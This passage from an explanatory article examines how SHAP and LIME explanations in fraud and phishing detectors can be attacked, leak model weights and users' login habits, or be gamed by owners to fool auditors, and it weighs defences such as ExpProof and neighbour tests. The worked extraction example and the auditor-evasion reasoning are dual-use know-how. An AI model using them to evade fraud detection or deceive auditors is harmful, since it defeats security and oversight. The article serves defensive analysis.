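An analyst's practical defence is to treat the feature list as leads and decide separately whether to close the alert. The monitoring software can also repeat the explanation on slightly altered, realistic versions of the input and mark the features that appear every time. This should expose fragile lists, though a stable list can still be wrong. Rajhans and Khawarev retrained their models on attacked examples, which raised XGBoost's average accuracy on phishing pages under the stronger attack from 37%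 to 76% but lowered the random forest's by about 5 percentage points on the same data. These results cover only the models' decisions, so they don't show that the explanations also became more stable.

### What explanations reveal to their readers

If an intruder sees "new device" at the top of an alert's explanation, they may make the next attempt from a device that looks familiar. With enough explanations, the intruder can also learn how the model works and something about its training data.

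Suppose the login hour contributes linearly to the risk. Its SHAP score is then a fixed weight times the difference between the login hour and the average hour in the background data. A login at 22:00 gets a score of 0.30 for its hour, and one at 18:00 gets 0.18. The weight is (0.30 − 0.18)/4 = 0.03 per hour, so the average is 0.30/0.03 = 10 hours before 22:00, or noon.

The weight reveals something about the model, and if the background data is the account owner's login history, the average also reveals something about that person, which an intruder could use to choose a less suspicious login time. The intruder could also work out a linear model's weights from the risk scores alone. With 20 features, this would take 21 scores, while two explanations would be enough if every feature differed between the two logins. Each explanation of a more complicated detector would reveal less, but a sudden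 jump in a feature's attribution between two similar logins could still expose a threshold.

The proofs in *ExpProof* don't prevent this. They are guaranteed to reveal nothing beyond what the predictions and explanations already do, but the customer can still learn about the model from those.

A company can limit the information its explanations leak by showing fewer of them, listing only the top features or rounding the scores. Analysts can usually work with coarse ratings like those in AWS's fraud service, since they need to know which records to open, not the exact scores. The company could give people whose logins it has refused a general reason and a way to appeal, and keep the detailed scores within the security team.

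The same limits can make an audit useless. Rounded scores may hide a small but systematic dependence on country, and query limits can stop an auditor from testing for it. An auditor's perturbed inputs may also look much like an attempt to copy the model. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that an owner might disguise a model's behaviour to protect it from copying rather than to hide anything harmful. But an auditor who accepts this as a reason for altered outputs cannot check whether the owner's claim is true.

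It is better to give auditors more access than other readers. An auditor should be able to send many queries, see unrounded outputs and choose the background records, under a duty of confidentiality and perhaps on the owner's premises. The auditor can mix the queries with ordinary traffic and send them at a normal rate, so that the owner is less likely to recognise the audit. Giving everyone else less detail protects the model from most readers without letting its owner control what the auditor finds.

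### Defences against informed attackers

Checks on background data had the clearest test against an adaptive attacker, and they failed it. In the study by Laberge and colleagues, the company knew which statistical tests the auditor would run and chose records that would pass them. If the auditor selected the records at random, the company could not choose them, even if it knew the tests.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested their defence against models designed to deceive LIME and SHAP, but not against models also designed to evade the neighbour test. They did consider that a model's owner might notice a run of queries about similar inputs, and they suggest shuffling the queries to prevent this. An owner who knew about the test might also try to keep the model's decisions on perturbed inputs consistent with those on nearby real records. That would probably limit how much the owner could hide,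 but measuring the limit would require an experiment.

Chauhan and colleagues tested SHLIME with existing attacks on LIME and SHAP rather than one aimed at SHLIME, and acknowledge that this prevents a fair comparison. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked their retrained models directly, but measured only whether the decisions held up. An attacker who tries to change the explanations as much as possible could do more damage than their results suggest.

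*ExpProof* has the strongest guarantee because it doesn't depend on guessing the owner's strategy. An owner who departs from the agreed calculation has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof. An informed owner would therefore put the deception into the model before committing to it. An auditor could respond by running the neighbour test on the committed model. The commitment wouldn't make the test more accurate, but it would stop the owner from passing with one model and deploying another.
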